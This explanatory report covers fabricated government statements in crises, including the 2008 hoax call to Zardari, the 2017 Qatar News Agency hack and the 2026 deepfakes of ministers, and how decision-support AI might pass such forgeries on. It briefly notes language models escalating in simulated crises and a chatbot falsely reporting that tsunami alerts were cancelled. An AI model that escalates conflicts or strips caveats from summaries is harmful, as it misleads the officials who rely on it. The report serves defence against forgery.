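# How decision-support AI should handle fabricated official statements in international crises

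## What fabricated official statements are and how they reach an AI system

A fabricated official statement is a threat, order or announcement falsely attributed to a government. It may be a letter on a copied letterhead, a phone call in a cloned voice, a video altered to change what a minister says, or a post from a hijacked account. Such forgery is much older than AI, but convincing fake voices and faces are now cheap to make, and foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and armed forces have begun to use AI systems to read, translate and summarize what they receive. In an international crisis, an AI system may therefore process a forgery before any official with the authority to respond learns of it, and that official may have only minutes or hours to act.

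### Channel and content

An official statement is any message issued in the name of a government, its leader, a ministry or its armed forces. It arrives through a channel, such as a telephone line, an account, a website, a diplomatic cable or a hotline between capitals. Channel authenticity is how strongly the evidence shows that the named office controlled the channel and sent the message. Content plausibility is how well the message fits what analysts already know or believe. A source label is the name displayed as the sender. Anyone can type that name, so it doesn't show who sent the message until someone checks it.

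A fabricated statement can come from a genuine channel if someone other than its owner takes control of it. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, recalls that in 2023 hackers broke into broadcasts in border regions and aired a fake declaration of martial law by President Putin. In 2017, intruders similarly planted false remarks on Qatar's state news agency.

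Because a channel can be authentic while the content is false, and the reverse, an analyst can meet four cases:

- Authentic channel, true content: India's foreign ministry warned on X in November 2026 that a video of Russia's foreign minister was fake, according to Webindia123's *Delhi Police registers FIR over doctored video of Russian FM* (2026).
- Authentic channel, false content: Russia alleged in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a charge that Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* calls phony.
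- False channel, plausible content: a doctored video of May 2025 showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, as The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) explained.
- False channel, implausible content: a letter "firing" a Pakistani air vice marshal repeated one of his phrases so often that Lead Stories' *FAKE Letter Does NOT Show Pakistan Fired Air Vice Marshal Aurangzeb Ahmed* (2025) took it for satire.

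Only the video and the letter are fabricated statements. The dirty-bomb charge was a lie, but the Russian government itself told it. Drollette summarises an argument by the analyst Polina Sinovets that Moscow made the charge to justify in advance its own possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. An AI system that marked the allegation "false" and dropped it would have discarded an important clue to Moscow's possible intentions.

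A true message can also be implausible. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) mentions that India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022. If an Indian officer had telephoned Islamabad within minutes to explain, a sceptical analyst would have had good reason to mistake the true explanation for a cover story.

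### Why a crisis makes checking harder

Beaty notes that half of the engagement with a viral post can be over in less than two hours, which is faster than most fact-checkers and moderators work. A commander who fears an incoming strike has even less time to check whether a statement is real.

The number of messages also rises when people have the least attention to spare. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025, and fact-checkers told the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that false claims surged on 7 May and grew worse the next day. India's Press Information Bureau kept a numbered list of false claims from the crisis. It included a claim that a pilot had been captured alive and a WhatsApp rumour that cash machines would close for a few days, both of which someone had to check. The analyst Herb Lin, whom Drollette quotes, expects AI to increase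 the danger of nuclear escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict) partly by "overloading analysts, compressing decision timelines".

Forged threats are also harder to spot in a crisis because everyone already expects hostility. In quiet times, a threat from a neighbour stands out and invites a second look. The forger follows the same news as the analyst and can write a threat that fits it. Plausible content is therefore weaker evidence that a statement is genuine, though it still counts for something.

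Disbelieving everything is not safe either. Beaty describes what legal scholars call the liar's dividend: once people know that fakes are common, they find it easier to dismiss real evidence and may hesitate over a genuine warning.

### Decision-support AI in use

Decision-support AI summarises information, assesses it or recommends actions, but people make the decisions. The best-documented example is at the US State Department. Its staff wrote an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the government fund that paid for much of the department's AI. The department introduced a chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The same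 platform supports more than 120 other projects, and the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) lists crisis-management tools among them.

Other models work inside the cable system. The State Department's (2025) inventory of its AI uses lists software that extracts names and topics from cables, scores their sentiment and suggests who should receive them. Practitioners mostly describe modest uses. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported on a pilot in which participants used chatbots for media monitoring and for rough translations that human translators could verify. The Belfer Center (2025) also lists media analysis, translation and briefings as daily uses, although it opens with a more ambitious, invented episode in which an AI platform helps the Secretary of State settle a maritime standoff before his plane lands in Berlin.

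*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) names AI tools that US intelligence agencies and armed forces were using or developing. Thousands of analysts across all eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material, where forged letters and videos circulate. A US Pacific Air Forces team had built a prototype that condensed incoming mission reports for commanders. The Marine Corps had a model called Hermes for synthesising data and refining courses of action. The products have probably changed since 2024, but these examples show which tasks the services wanted to hand over to AI.

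In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tried some of those tasks on Microsoft Copilot. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well. Its answers about its own military uses changed from one day to the next, and questioning produced the answer that it suited long-term analysis better than situations needing immediate judgement. That answer is weak evidence because it is a model's description of itself, but the researchers observed the inconsistency directly and treat it as a major concern for any military use.

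### The path of one message

In a hypothetical case, an unknown account posts a forty-second audio clip in Urdu. The caption names a Pakistani general, and the voice orders nuclear forces onto alert. A foreign ministry's AI system collects the clip.

At collection, the system stores a copy of the clip, the caption and the name of the account that posted this copy, which may not be the original poster. A standard called C2PA could help trace the source, because it lets cameras and software attach a digital signature recording how a file was made, but Beaty finds that social media platforms have made little use of it. The account behind a claim can also disappear before anyone checks it, as The Quint found when it examined a claim about a radiation leak in Pakistan.

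A language model that works on text then needs a transcript of the recording. The general's name is kept from the caption, but the transcript leaves out the voice, background noise, cuts and odd cadence that might have exposed the forgery. Translation removes further clues. In May 2025 a forged "Radiological Safety Bulletin" purported to show Pakistan's government confirming a leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* pointed to spelling mistakes in it. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral claims of radiation leak in Pakistan are false* reported the ministry's objection that the language and style did not match official drafting. A good machine translation of such a document would be fluent and correctly spelled, and a human translator who verified it would be checking its meaning rather than its authorship.

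When a system searches for related material, a step called retrieval, one forgery can appear as many reports. Alt News named four verified accounts that had shared the forged bulletin, as well as an article on the website OpIndia. A search would return five hits with one origin, which analysts call circular reporting. An authentic embassy cable can also pass on a forgery, for example when an officer writes home that local media are carrying a general's order, and the order is a fake audio clip from an unknown source. A system that records only "source: embassy cable" would then give the clip the embassy's credibility.

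The model's training cutoff also matters at this point. When the State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, the chatbot's knowledge cutoff moved back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. A model with that cutoff has no training data on the 2025 fighting, so it may treat true reports about the aftermath as implausible unless retrieval supplies the missing year.

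The system then writes a summary. Caballero and Jenkins warn that invented details in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if senior leaders rely on it. A summary can also mislead by leaving out a caveat. The OpIndia article described the bulletin's "confirmed" leak but conceded that the document "could well be fake". If the article were cut to one sentence, that concession is the part most likely to be lost. In the hypothetical case, "an unverified clip, said to be of General X" becomes "General X has ordered a nuclear alert".

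The recommendation stage works from that sentence. Its options may be sensible responses to a real alert, but the model's input does not show that this alert is in doubt. Some language models have also tended towards escalation in simulated crises, which makes losing the caveat more dangerous. A system can avoid these losses by keeping the original file, the account it came from and its verification status attached to the text at every step, and showing them beside the summary.

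### The nuclear-alert audio of May 2025

The invented clip is based on a real but poorly documented case. In Modern Diplomacy, the doctoral researcher Adan Mirza wrote that after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May 2025, fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread widely and sent "panic across the region". Beaty repeated the story in September but made a weaker claim, that the May fakes "had the potential" to heighten the risk of escalation. Neither writer names the commander, quotes the recording or identifies an official who acted on it. The clip is reasonable evidence of what forgers will attempt, but not that a fake moved two nuclear powers closer to war.

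The forged radiation bulletin from the same month is much better documented. Anand's *Fabricated Letter Shared as Pakistan Recently Confirming Detection of Radiation* found that a single post of it drew more than 400,000 views. A ministry spokesman told Geo Fact Check by telephone that the bulletin was "outrightly fake" (*Fake document claims radiation leak in Pakistan after India conflict*). The wider rumour that India had hit a nuclear site at Kirana Hills also took up officials' time. Factly notes that on 12 May an Indian air marshal had to deny the strike, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked.

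### The minister deepfakes of November 2026

A deepfake is a recording that AI has generated or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. On 1 November 2026 the news agency ANI posted genuine footage of India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, at a G20 meeting in Atlanta, describing talks with Russia, Europe and Ukraine about shipping, grain and energy. Someone then put new words over the same footage. In the altered version, according to *Deepfakes of Indian and Russian Foreign Affairs Ministers Go Viral* (Anika K, 2026), Jaishankar says he is saddened that a Russian minister answered his call for peace by sneering about India's own conflict with China. In a second fake, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, says that trade gives India no right to advise Moscow and that India is neither an ally nor a superpower.

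The two clips support each other because one reports a Russian insult and the other appears to show Russian contempt. A system that counted matching reports would therefore have assigned higher confidence with each fake it received. Anika K exposed the first clip by finding the original footage and running the audio through detectors, one of which rated it 99.4% likely to contain AI-generated speech. Neither check is possible with only a transcript. Press accounts of the Lavrov clip also soon differed. The ANI report on Webindia123 described an attack on India over its internal affairs and oil purchases, while Anika K quotes lines about foreign policy.

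The documented effects were quick and limited. Hindustan Times' *MEA debunks fake post attributing remarks on Russia-Ukraine war to Jaishankar* (2026) shows that India's foreign ministry had denounced the Jaishankar fake by early afternoon on 3 November. The ministry and the Russian embassy both rejected the Lavrov video the same day. Delhi police then opened a forgery and defamation case over a senior lawyer's alleged sharing of the video, as the Russian daily Kommersant's *На адвоката в Индии завели уголовное дело из-за поддельного видео с Лавровым* (2026) also reported. None of these accounts mentions a change in relations between the two governments. Both governments had reason to deny the fakes at once, and neither expected an attack from the other.

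Forgers have continued to fabricate official statements. On 3 December 2026, days before the likely signing of a trade agreement, India's Ministry of External Affairs and the EU's delegation both said that a video of the EU ambassador criticising India was fake, according to IANS's *MEA debunks fake video featuring EU Ambassador, warns against AI-generated content* (2026).

The feared effects are much more serious. Mirza imagines a cloned voice pushing India or Pakistan past "the point of no return", and Lin's scenarios of nuclear escalation are explicitly hypothetical. In these accounts, the closest case to a documented AI failure is from July 2025, when the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that Pacific tsunami alerts had been cancelled. Grok is a public chatbot and the error was its own, so this is not an example of a ministry's system passing a forgery to a minister. Evidence of leaders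 responding to a false statement as if it were real comes from the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president and the 2017 Qatar hack, both before the deepfake era.

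## Two crises set off by false statements: Pakistan in 2008 and Qatar in 2017

In November 2008 a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. A return call would probably have exposed the impostor. In May 2017 intruders published fabricated remarks attributed to the emir of Qatar on the website of Qatar's state news agency. Because the website was genuine, checking the sender's address would have made the remarks look more credible.

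### The threat to President Zardari

On the evening of 26 November 2008, ten gunmen began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed 172 people. Indian officials soon blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, happened to be visiting Delhi. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn revealed the hoax on 6 December, relying on unnamed political, diplomatic and security sources. Nayak and Krepon (2012), in *The Unfinished Crisis*, added the American side from interviews with US officials. The two accounts give this sequence:

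- Friday 28 November, late evening: A man calling himself Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, rang the presidency in Islamabad. Senior staff skipped the usual checks and put him through to President Asif Ali Zardari. Zardari used conciliatory language, but the caller threatened military action if Pakistan did not move against the people behind the attack.
- Friday night: Many in the presidency believed that India was preparing for war. Officials advised the prime minister to return from Lahore and began telephoning Washington. A member of the US National Security Council staff heard about the threat from a foreign diplomat, and at first wondered whether anyone had called Zardari at all.
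- Overnight or on Saturday (accounts differ): Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, tried to reach Mukherjee. When she could not, she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was about to attack. He eventually told her that he had made no such call.
- Saturday 29 November, morning: Pakistani fighter jets flew patrols with live ammunition.
- Saturday afternoon: Pakistani security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical. One raised the possibility of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.
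- Saturday, late evening: The tension eased, about 24 hours after the call.

Zardari still believed that he had spoken to Mukherjee. The Indian broadcaster Karan Thapar recalls in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011) that on Saturday afternoon Zardari asked him to advise Mukherjee "not to ring and threaten people". Thapar passed this on, and Mukherjee denied calling. On Sunday, at the request of India's high commissioner, Thapar rang Zardari to assure him that the call was a hoax. Zardari disagreed, because his staff had noted the number, but he said the matter was closed.

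The alert therefore ended before the president accepted that the call was fake. Evidence about India's armed forces probably did more to calm Islamabad than the argument over who had called. India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, had told the US ambassador on Saturday that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. On Sunday a Pakistani army spokesman also denied that India had mobilised.

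The threat seems to have grown as people passed it on. In Dawn's account, the caller said India would act if Pakistan did not. The National Security Council staff member heard that India would launch a war the following day. Rice wrote in her memoir, quoted in NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, that a White House aide told her the Indians had "decided to go to war". A summary that omits the caller's condition presents a demand as a declaration of war. All three versions are recollections, though, so faulty memory may explain some of the difference.

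### The check that staff skipped

A top official in Islamabad told Dawn that the bypassed procedure was more serious than the caller's identity. Staff should have written down the number and the message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the high commission and then rung back, but they did none of this. Bokhari likewise reports in *Might Hoax Call Have Triggered A War?* that in normal times a senior official would have called Delhi before connecting anyone to the president. Dawn attributes the lapse to the tension over Mumbai, which also made the check necessary. The authorities tightened the procedure afterwards.

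The caller had less success with the Americans. Dawn reports that he also tried to reach Rice but that "specific checks" stopped him. Nayak and Krepon add that the White House switchboard received a "clearly suspicious call" for President Bush and did not put it through. They report as fact that this was the same man who called Zardari. For the attempt on Rice, they cite only a State Department official's guess that it was the same impostor, although Pakistani officials told Bokhari that it was. No account describes the American checks, which may have been a formal procedure or just an experienced operator's suspicion of how the man sounded.

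A return call would very probably have exposed the impostor, since Mukherjee denied the conversation as soon as anyone reached him. Pakistani officials would have had to find the number independently, because an impostor can supply his own. Getting through might also have taken time. Rice did not succeed at first, even with the State Department's operations center dialling for her. But the presidency could instead have asked Qureshi, who was still in Delhi and had spoken to the real Mukherjee that evening. His answer would have given it a first-hand account to compare with the threat.

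### The dispute over the number

Pakistan based its claim that the call was genuine on caller ID, which showed a Delhi number. The information minister, Sherry Rehman, said it was "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim*. Some Pakistani diplomats and intelligence officials concluded that a mischief-maker inside the ministry had used the line. Indian officials replied that nobody had called from any of the ministry's numbers and suggested that someone had manipulated the caller ID.

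The Indian explanation was technically possible. The caller's side supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so a caller with suitable equipment can display someone else's. Pakistani officials could check the number against the ministry's directory, but that would establish only whose number it was. They would have had to trace the call through the telephone network to learn where it came from. Even if the trace led to the ministry, someone other than the minister could have made the call.

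President Zardari nevertheless trusted the number for at least two days, despite the minister's own denial. Rehman was still defending it more than a week after the call. A decision-support AI would have made the same mistake as Zardari if it had logged the source as "Indian foreign ministry" without noting that this came from caller ID.

### A mistaken confirmation from Delhi

On 1 December Gaitri Kumar, the Indian foreign ministry official responsible for the Americas, wrongly told a US diplomat in Delhi that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. Later that day India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, told the US ambassador, David Mulford, that no such call had taken place and that he would have known if it had. Kumar corrected herself on 3 December. The next day Mulford reported to Washington that his embassy "now believes" the call never happened. Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces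 his leaked message in full.

Kumar did not explain her error. The embassy suspected that she had drawn a false inference from talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari telephoned India's prime minister and Mukherjee had to take the call in his place. Kumar may have known about the notes and assumed that the conversation had taken place. The Hindu found the confusion surprising because Menon had already discussed other hoax calls with the ambassador on 29 November.

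This episode suggests that one return call may not be enough to verify a statement. The Americans spoke in person to a real official from the right ministry, and she confirmed a conversation that had not occurred. She had no direct knowledge of whether it had. Narayanan's denial carried more weight because he explained why he would have known, and Mukherjee's carried more still because he was the supposed speaker. An analyst, or an AI system that logs confirmations, should therefore record both the office of the person confirming a message and how that person knows about it.

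### The prisoner with a mobile phone

A year after the call, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited unnamed investigators who named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a phone with a British SIM card in Hyderabad jail in Pakistan. By their account, he first rang Mukherjee's office, claiming to be Zardari. The Indians began to check his identity, and an operator told him that the minister would get back to him. Sheikh then rang Zardari, claiming to be Mukherjee, then called Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, and finally tried to reach Rice.

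The investigators also concluded that the Delhi number came from a second, genuine call, which India's foreign ministry had made to check on the man claiming to be Zardari. If they were right, Pakistan's best evidence for the threat was a record of Indian staff doing the check that Pakistani staff had skipped. Dawn did not report what the two sides said on that call, or why it failed to clear up the confusion immediately.

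The story is plausible but unproven. A named prisons official confirmed that staff had found mobile phones and SIM cards on Sheikh in the jail, so he had the means. The army's spokesman said he could not believe the report. Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency never questioned Sheikh about the Mumbai attacks. The journalist Nadir Hassan first dismissed the story as fantasy, but came round to it in *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, partly because of the phones and partly because neither Zardari nor Kayani gained anything from a leak that made both look foolish. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, treats Sheikh's guilt as settled, but offers no new evidence in the published extract from his book.

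### How much the hoax call caused

The call's clearest effect was the air force alert. The patrols began within hours, and Pakistani officials linked them to the threat. One told Dawn that war might not have been imminent "but it was not possible to take any chances". The night of emergency diplomacy also followed directly from the call.

Other effects are harder to separate from the existing crisis. Dawn treats the special plane that fetched Qureshi from Delhi as part of the panic. But Bisaria, in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*, writes that a furious Mukherjee phoned Qureshi and advised him to leave India immediately, which would explain the plane without any hoax. (Bisaria dates the conversation to 27 November, while Mukherjee and the leaked cable place it on the 28th.) Dawn also credits the scare with bringing Rice to the region in early December. She might well have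 gone anyway, since Nayak and Krepon describe high-level visits as the standard American response to earlier crises between the two countries.

The real conversation may account for part of the war scare. In Rice's memoir, Mukherjee told her that Qureshi, Pakistan's foreign minister, had misunderstood his stern words. Mukherjee told her he had said Pakistan was leaving India "no choice but to go to war". In Kumar's corrected version, Mukherjee read out prepared points and threatened nobody. Qureshi also said publicly that he had heard no threat. Whichever version is right, the impostor was lucky or well informed, because he posed as an angry Mukherjee on a night when the real one had just given Qureshi a stern message. The impostor's threat was also believable. According to Bisaria, Menon suggested to Mukherjee after the attack that India could hit Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters with a cruise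 missile.

Some Indian officials suspected that Pakistan had invented the whole affair. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, accused people in Pakistan of using the story to divert attention from the attack's origins. Dawn quoted an Indian newspaper report that the foreign ministry in Delhi believed Pakistani military intelligence was involved. But Thapar recalled that Zardari complained to him privately a week before the story appeared in print, which counts against the suspicion. Pakistani officials may have exploited the call later, but Zardari seems to have believed it was real.

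The call turned a tense weekend into an armed alert, and such alerts can cause accidents, but the evidence that it nearly started a war is much thinner than the headlines suggest. A former National Security Council official told Nayak and Krepon that the call "changed everything" and risked letting events spin out of control. Yet most of the US officials they interviewed considered the Mumbai crisis less dangerous than those of 1999 and 2001–02. A US embassy cable of 1 December, which Dawn later published, reported that most observers expected India to respond with diplomatic pressure. The Washington Times (2008) reported no known major troop movements in the nine days after the siege.

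### The intrusion into the Qatar News Agency

The 2017 deception took more than a month to prepare. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* sets out what Qatari investigators said about the preparations. Dawn's *Qatar probes ‘shameful’ hacking as Gulf split exposed* (2017) covers the first day:

- 19 April: Intruders entered the agency's computer system remotely and installed malicious programs, apparently to collect the login details of all its staff. They could then publish stories just as the agency's journalists did.
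- 20 May: The intruders made a final check of the system, as President Trump was about to arrive in Saudi Arabia for a summit.
- 23 May: The emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, attended a military ceremony. Numerous witnesses later confirmed that he gave no speech.
- 24 May, shortly after midnight: The agency's website carried inflammatory remarks from the speech that he had not given. They touched on Iran, Hamas, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and supposed tensions with Trump. The agency's Twitter account added that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from several nearby countries.
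- The following hours: Qatar's government announced that hackers had broken into the site, and the foreign ministry denied the story about the ambassadors. The attack lasted four hours. Many hours after the denial, broadcasters and newspapers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were still reporting the emir's remarks.
- 5 June: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar.
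- 7 June: Qatar's interior ministry published preliminary findings that hackers had exploited a weakness in the agency's website. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation and Britain's National Crime Agency had helped with the investigation.

A reader who checked the web address on 24 May would have found it correct, and one who then looked for a second official source would have found the agency's Twitter account, which the same intruders controlled. An AI system that gave extra weight to official domains and verified accounts would have rated the false remarks as highly credible, at least until the government denied them.

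An outsider had some reason to be unsure whether to believe the agency's report or the ministry's denial, because a government that regrets a statement can always blame hackers. A better test was whether the reported speech had happened. The report placed it at a particular ceremony, and people who had been there could say that no speech took place.

### Who planted the remarks

According to early reports, US officials suspected Russian involvement. In July 2017 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed US intelligence officials, blamed the UAE instead. Newly analysed intelligence indicated that senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the false story appeared, according to Barth's summary in *Intel officials now believe UAE masterminded hack of Qatari news agency*. The US officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid others to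 do it. Qatar's interior ministry then said that it had traced an internet address linked to the attack to the UAE, but it did not directly accuse the Emirati government.

The UAE denied any role. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, called the report false and changed the subject to Qatar's alleged support for extremists. The minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, also rejected the report.

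The case against the UAE is more specific than the case against Russia because it includes a date and an account of a conversation. But the intelligence remains secret, and the officials who described it were anonymous. The internet address adds little, since attackers often route their traffic through machines in other countries. Both attributions could also be true, because the Emiratis could have hired Russian hackers. Emirati involvement is likely, but the identity of the hackers remains uncertain.

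### Why the denial worked so poorly

Qatar responded about as fast as any government could. Its Government Communications Office says in *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018) that it announced the intrusion immediately. Mukherjee's denial in 2008 came more slowly and failed to convince Zardari, yet the alert was over within a day. The outcomes differed because the recipients wanted different things. Pakistan's leaders were frightened and had every reason to welcome news that India was not about to attack, while Qatar's neighbours had a quarrel with Doha and the false remarks supported their side of it.

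The news agency Reuters was taken in by a smaller forgery during the same dispute. On 15 July 2017 it reported that six Arab countries had written to FIFA, football's governing body, asking it to strip Qatar of the 2022 World Cup. The story came from a fake website imitating the Swiss news outlet The Local. FIFA denied receiving any such letter, and Reuters withdrew the story, as Al-Bab recounts. Reuters had made a mistake and had an interest in correcting it, whereas Saudi and Emirati media insisted that the emir's remarks were real even after the Qatari government denied them.

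That makes it doubtful that the remarks caused the break of 5 June in the way that the hoax call caused the air patrols. Christopher Davidson of Durham University, whom Dawn quoted the day after the hack, pointed to long-standing divisions over matters such as Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood. When the neighbours cut ties, they accused Qatar of financing terrorism, a charge that did not depend on the remarks. Qatar's government calls the fake comments a "pretext", which implies that its neighbours would have acted on their grievances anyway. Barth judges more cautiously that the false report made an existing crisis worse. It probably affected the timing of the break and helped the neighbours justify it in public. Nobody can say with confidence whether they would have cut ties that summer without it.

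If Emirati officials did order the hack, at least one of the four governments knew that the emir had not made the remarks, and better authentication would not have changed its mind. It could still have helped everyone else. On the morning of 24 May, an analyst in a third country needed to know that the emir had probably not made the remarks and that his neighbours were treating them as real. As with Russia's "dirty bomb" charge, the falsehood was worth recording, because the neighbours' use of it gave twelve days' warning of the break. US officials faced a similar problem in 2008. They were confident that India had not made the threat, but one of them told Nayak and Krepon that "we still had to unwind the Pakistanis".

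## Checking who sent the message

A message in a government's name can be false in several ways. A stranger may have sent it, an intruder may have taken over the government's own account, or an official may have spoken without permission. A minister's genuine post can also be a mistake. An analyst, or a decision-support AI working for one, can tell these cases apart by asking four questions in order:

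1. Which device or account sent the message?
2. Who controlled that device or account at the time?
3. Did that person have the authority to speak or give orders for the office?
4. Did the office mean to say it?

Each answer depends on the ones before it. Whether India's foreign minister had the authority to threaten war matters only if the caller was the foreign minister. In 2008 Pakistan's presidency knew only which phone line the call appeared to come from, but assumed that this identified the speaker. In 2017 readers of the Qatar News Agency were on the right website but could not see who was controlling it.

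An AI system should therefore log four separate answers and allow "unknown" for any of them. If it stores a single trust score instead, strong evidence about the account can hide the lack of any evidence about the person using it.

| Evidence | What it can help establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Nothing by itself | Anyone can type any name |
| Caller ID | Which line placed the call | The caller supplies a false number, or someone else uses the real phone |
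| Verified account | Which account posted, and who normally controls it | An intruder takes it over, or the badge means less than it seems to |
| Web domain | Which organisation owns the site | A forger registers a similar address or breaks into the real site |
| Digital signature | Which key signed the text, and that nobody has altered it since | A thief copies the key, or the key is weak |
| Military authentication code | That the sender held secret material issued for such orders | Someone steals the codes or coerces their holder |

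None of this evidence shows whether the office meant what it sent.

### The Rubio account on Signal

In mid-June 2025 someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The cable's drafters thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice to gain access to information or accounts.

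The Signal account's display name looked like an official email address. A state.gov address on an email is some evidence of its origin, because mail servers can check whether the domain's owner has approved the server that sent it. Signal doesn't check display names this way. An AI system that logged the sender as "Marco Rubio, State Department" would have treated an unverified name as the sender's identity. The accurate entry would be "Signal account displaying the name marco.rubio@state.gov; controller unknown".

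The impostor who used AI to pose as Marco Rubio does not seem to have fooled anyone. Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one US official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". But even a crude attempt is worth taking seriously, because the suspected aim was to gain access to accounts, and a forger who gets into an official's real account can send messages from it. The State Department cable about the impostor also warned of a separate, Russia-linked campaign in which a fictitious department official tried to trick activists, journalists and scholars into giving an outside application access to their Gmail accounts.

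### Phone numbers

In another case, from spring 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called and texted elected officials and business executives. Lee cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some recipients heard a voice like hers, but that the calls did not come from her number. A mismatched number is a good reason for doubt, though officials sometimes borrow or change phones.

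A matching number is weaker evidence, because a caller can fake it. Phone companies in the United States and Canada have tried to prevent this with STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings. The highest rating means that the company knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. The lowest means only that the company knows where the call entered its network, and calls from abroad often get that rating or none. Most calls between governments cross a border, so the system is less useful for checking them. Even the highest rating doesn't confirm who is speaking.

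### Verified accounts and web addresses

A verification badge records a past decision by a social media company. On X, for example, a grey check mark identifies a government account, while anyone who pays for a subscription can get a blue one. An AI system that records both simply as "verified" loses that difference. Neither badge shows who is using the account now, and a ministry's account usually has several users.

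Web addresses have similar limits. Like other US federal sites, the website of NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has a banner that correctly explains that a .gov address belongs to an official US government organisation and that a lock symbol means a secure connection. But a secure connection only stops someone from altering the page on its way to the reader. It doesn't help if an intruder has already changed the page on the server, as happened in Qatar. A forger can also register an address that differs from the real one by a single letter or in its ending.

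An AI system should also check that it has the post itself, because whoever makes a screenshot of a verified account can edit the name, the badge and the words. Opening the account directly takes seconds and shows whether the post is there now, although the office may have deleted a real post.

### A tanker escort that did not happen

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz. About 20 million barrels of oil pass through the strait on a normal day, and traders had been preparing for a long closure. West Texas Intermediate, a crude oil benchmark, fell by as much as 19%, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. One fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in market value in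 ten minutes.

The post then disappeared. The White House confirmed that no escort had taken place, and a Department of Energy spokesperson blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip.

Oil prices were already volatile. Crude had reached $119 the day before, then lost nearly $34 in a few hours after President Trump told CBS that the war was "very complete, pretty much". Nervous traders probably made Tuesday's fall steeper than it would have been in a calm week, but Roytburg has good reason to blame the post for starting it.

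The account was Wright's, and nobody has suggested that it was hacked. A cabinet secretary can speak for the government, although news of a naval escort would more naturally come from the Pentagon. Only the last of the four questions reveals the problem, because according to the department, nobody had meant to announce an escort. That explanation omits who wrote the caption and what the clip showed. An office that had announced a planned escort too early could have given the same explanation, but in either case the office no longer stood by the statement.

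Like Russia's "dirty bomb" charge, the statement was false but not fabricated. It could have had military as well as financial effects, because an Iranian commander who believed the post would have concluded that American warships had entered the strait. An AI system that passes on a surprising official post should note which office has direct knowledge of the event (here, the Navy) and whether that office has confirmed it. It should also check soon afterwards whether the post has been deleted, since deletion, though not itself a retraction, strongly suggests that one may follow.

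### Codes on military orders

Armed forces check their most serious orders with secret codes rather than relying on recognising a commander's voice. A headquarters generally distributes the codes in advance, often in sealed packets. An order arrives with a code, and the recipients, usually two people working together, compare it with their own copy. A match is evidence that the sender held material that only authorised people should have, so it is relevant to both control and authority.

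A thief or a coerced officer can still send a valid code, and a crew can mistake an exercise message for a real one. Codes also help only the forces that hold them, so a foreign ministry that obtains a recording of another country's general cannot check his codes. But it can ask whether the order came through a channel from which the troops would accept orders.

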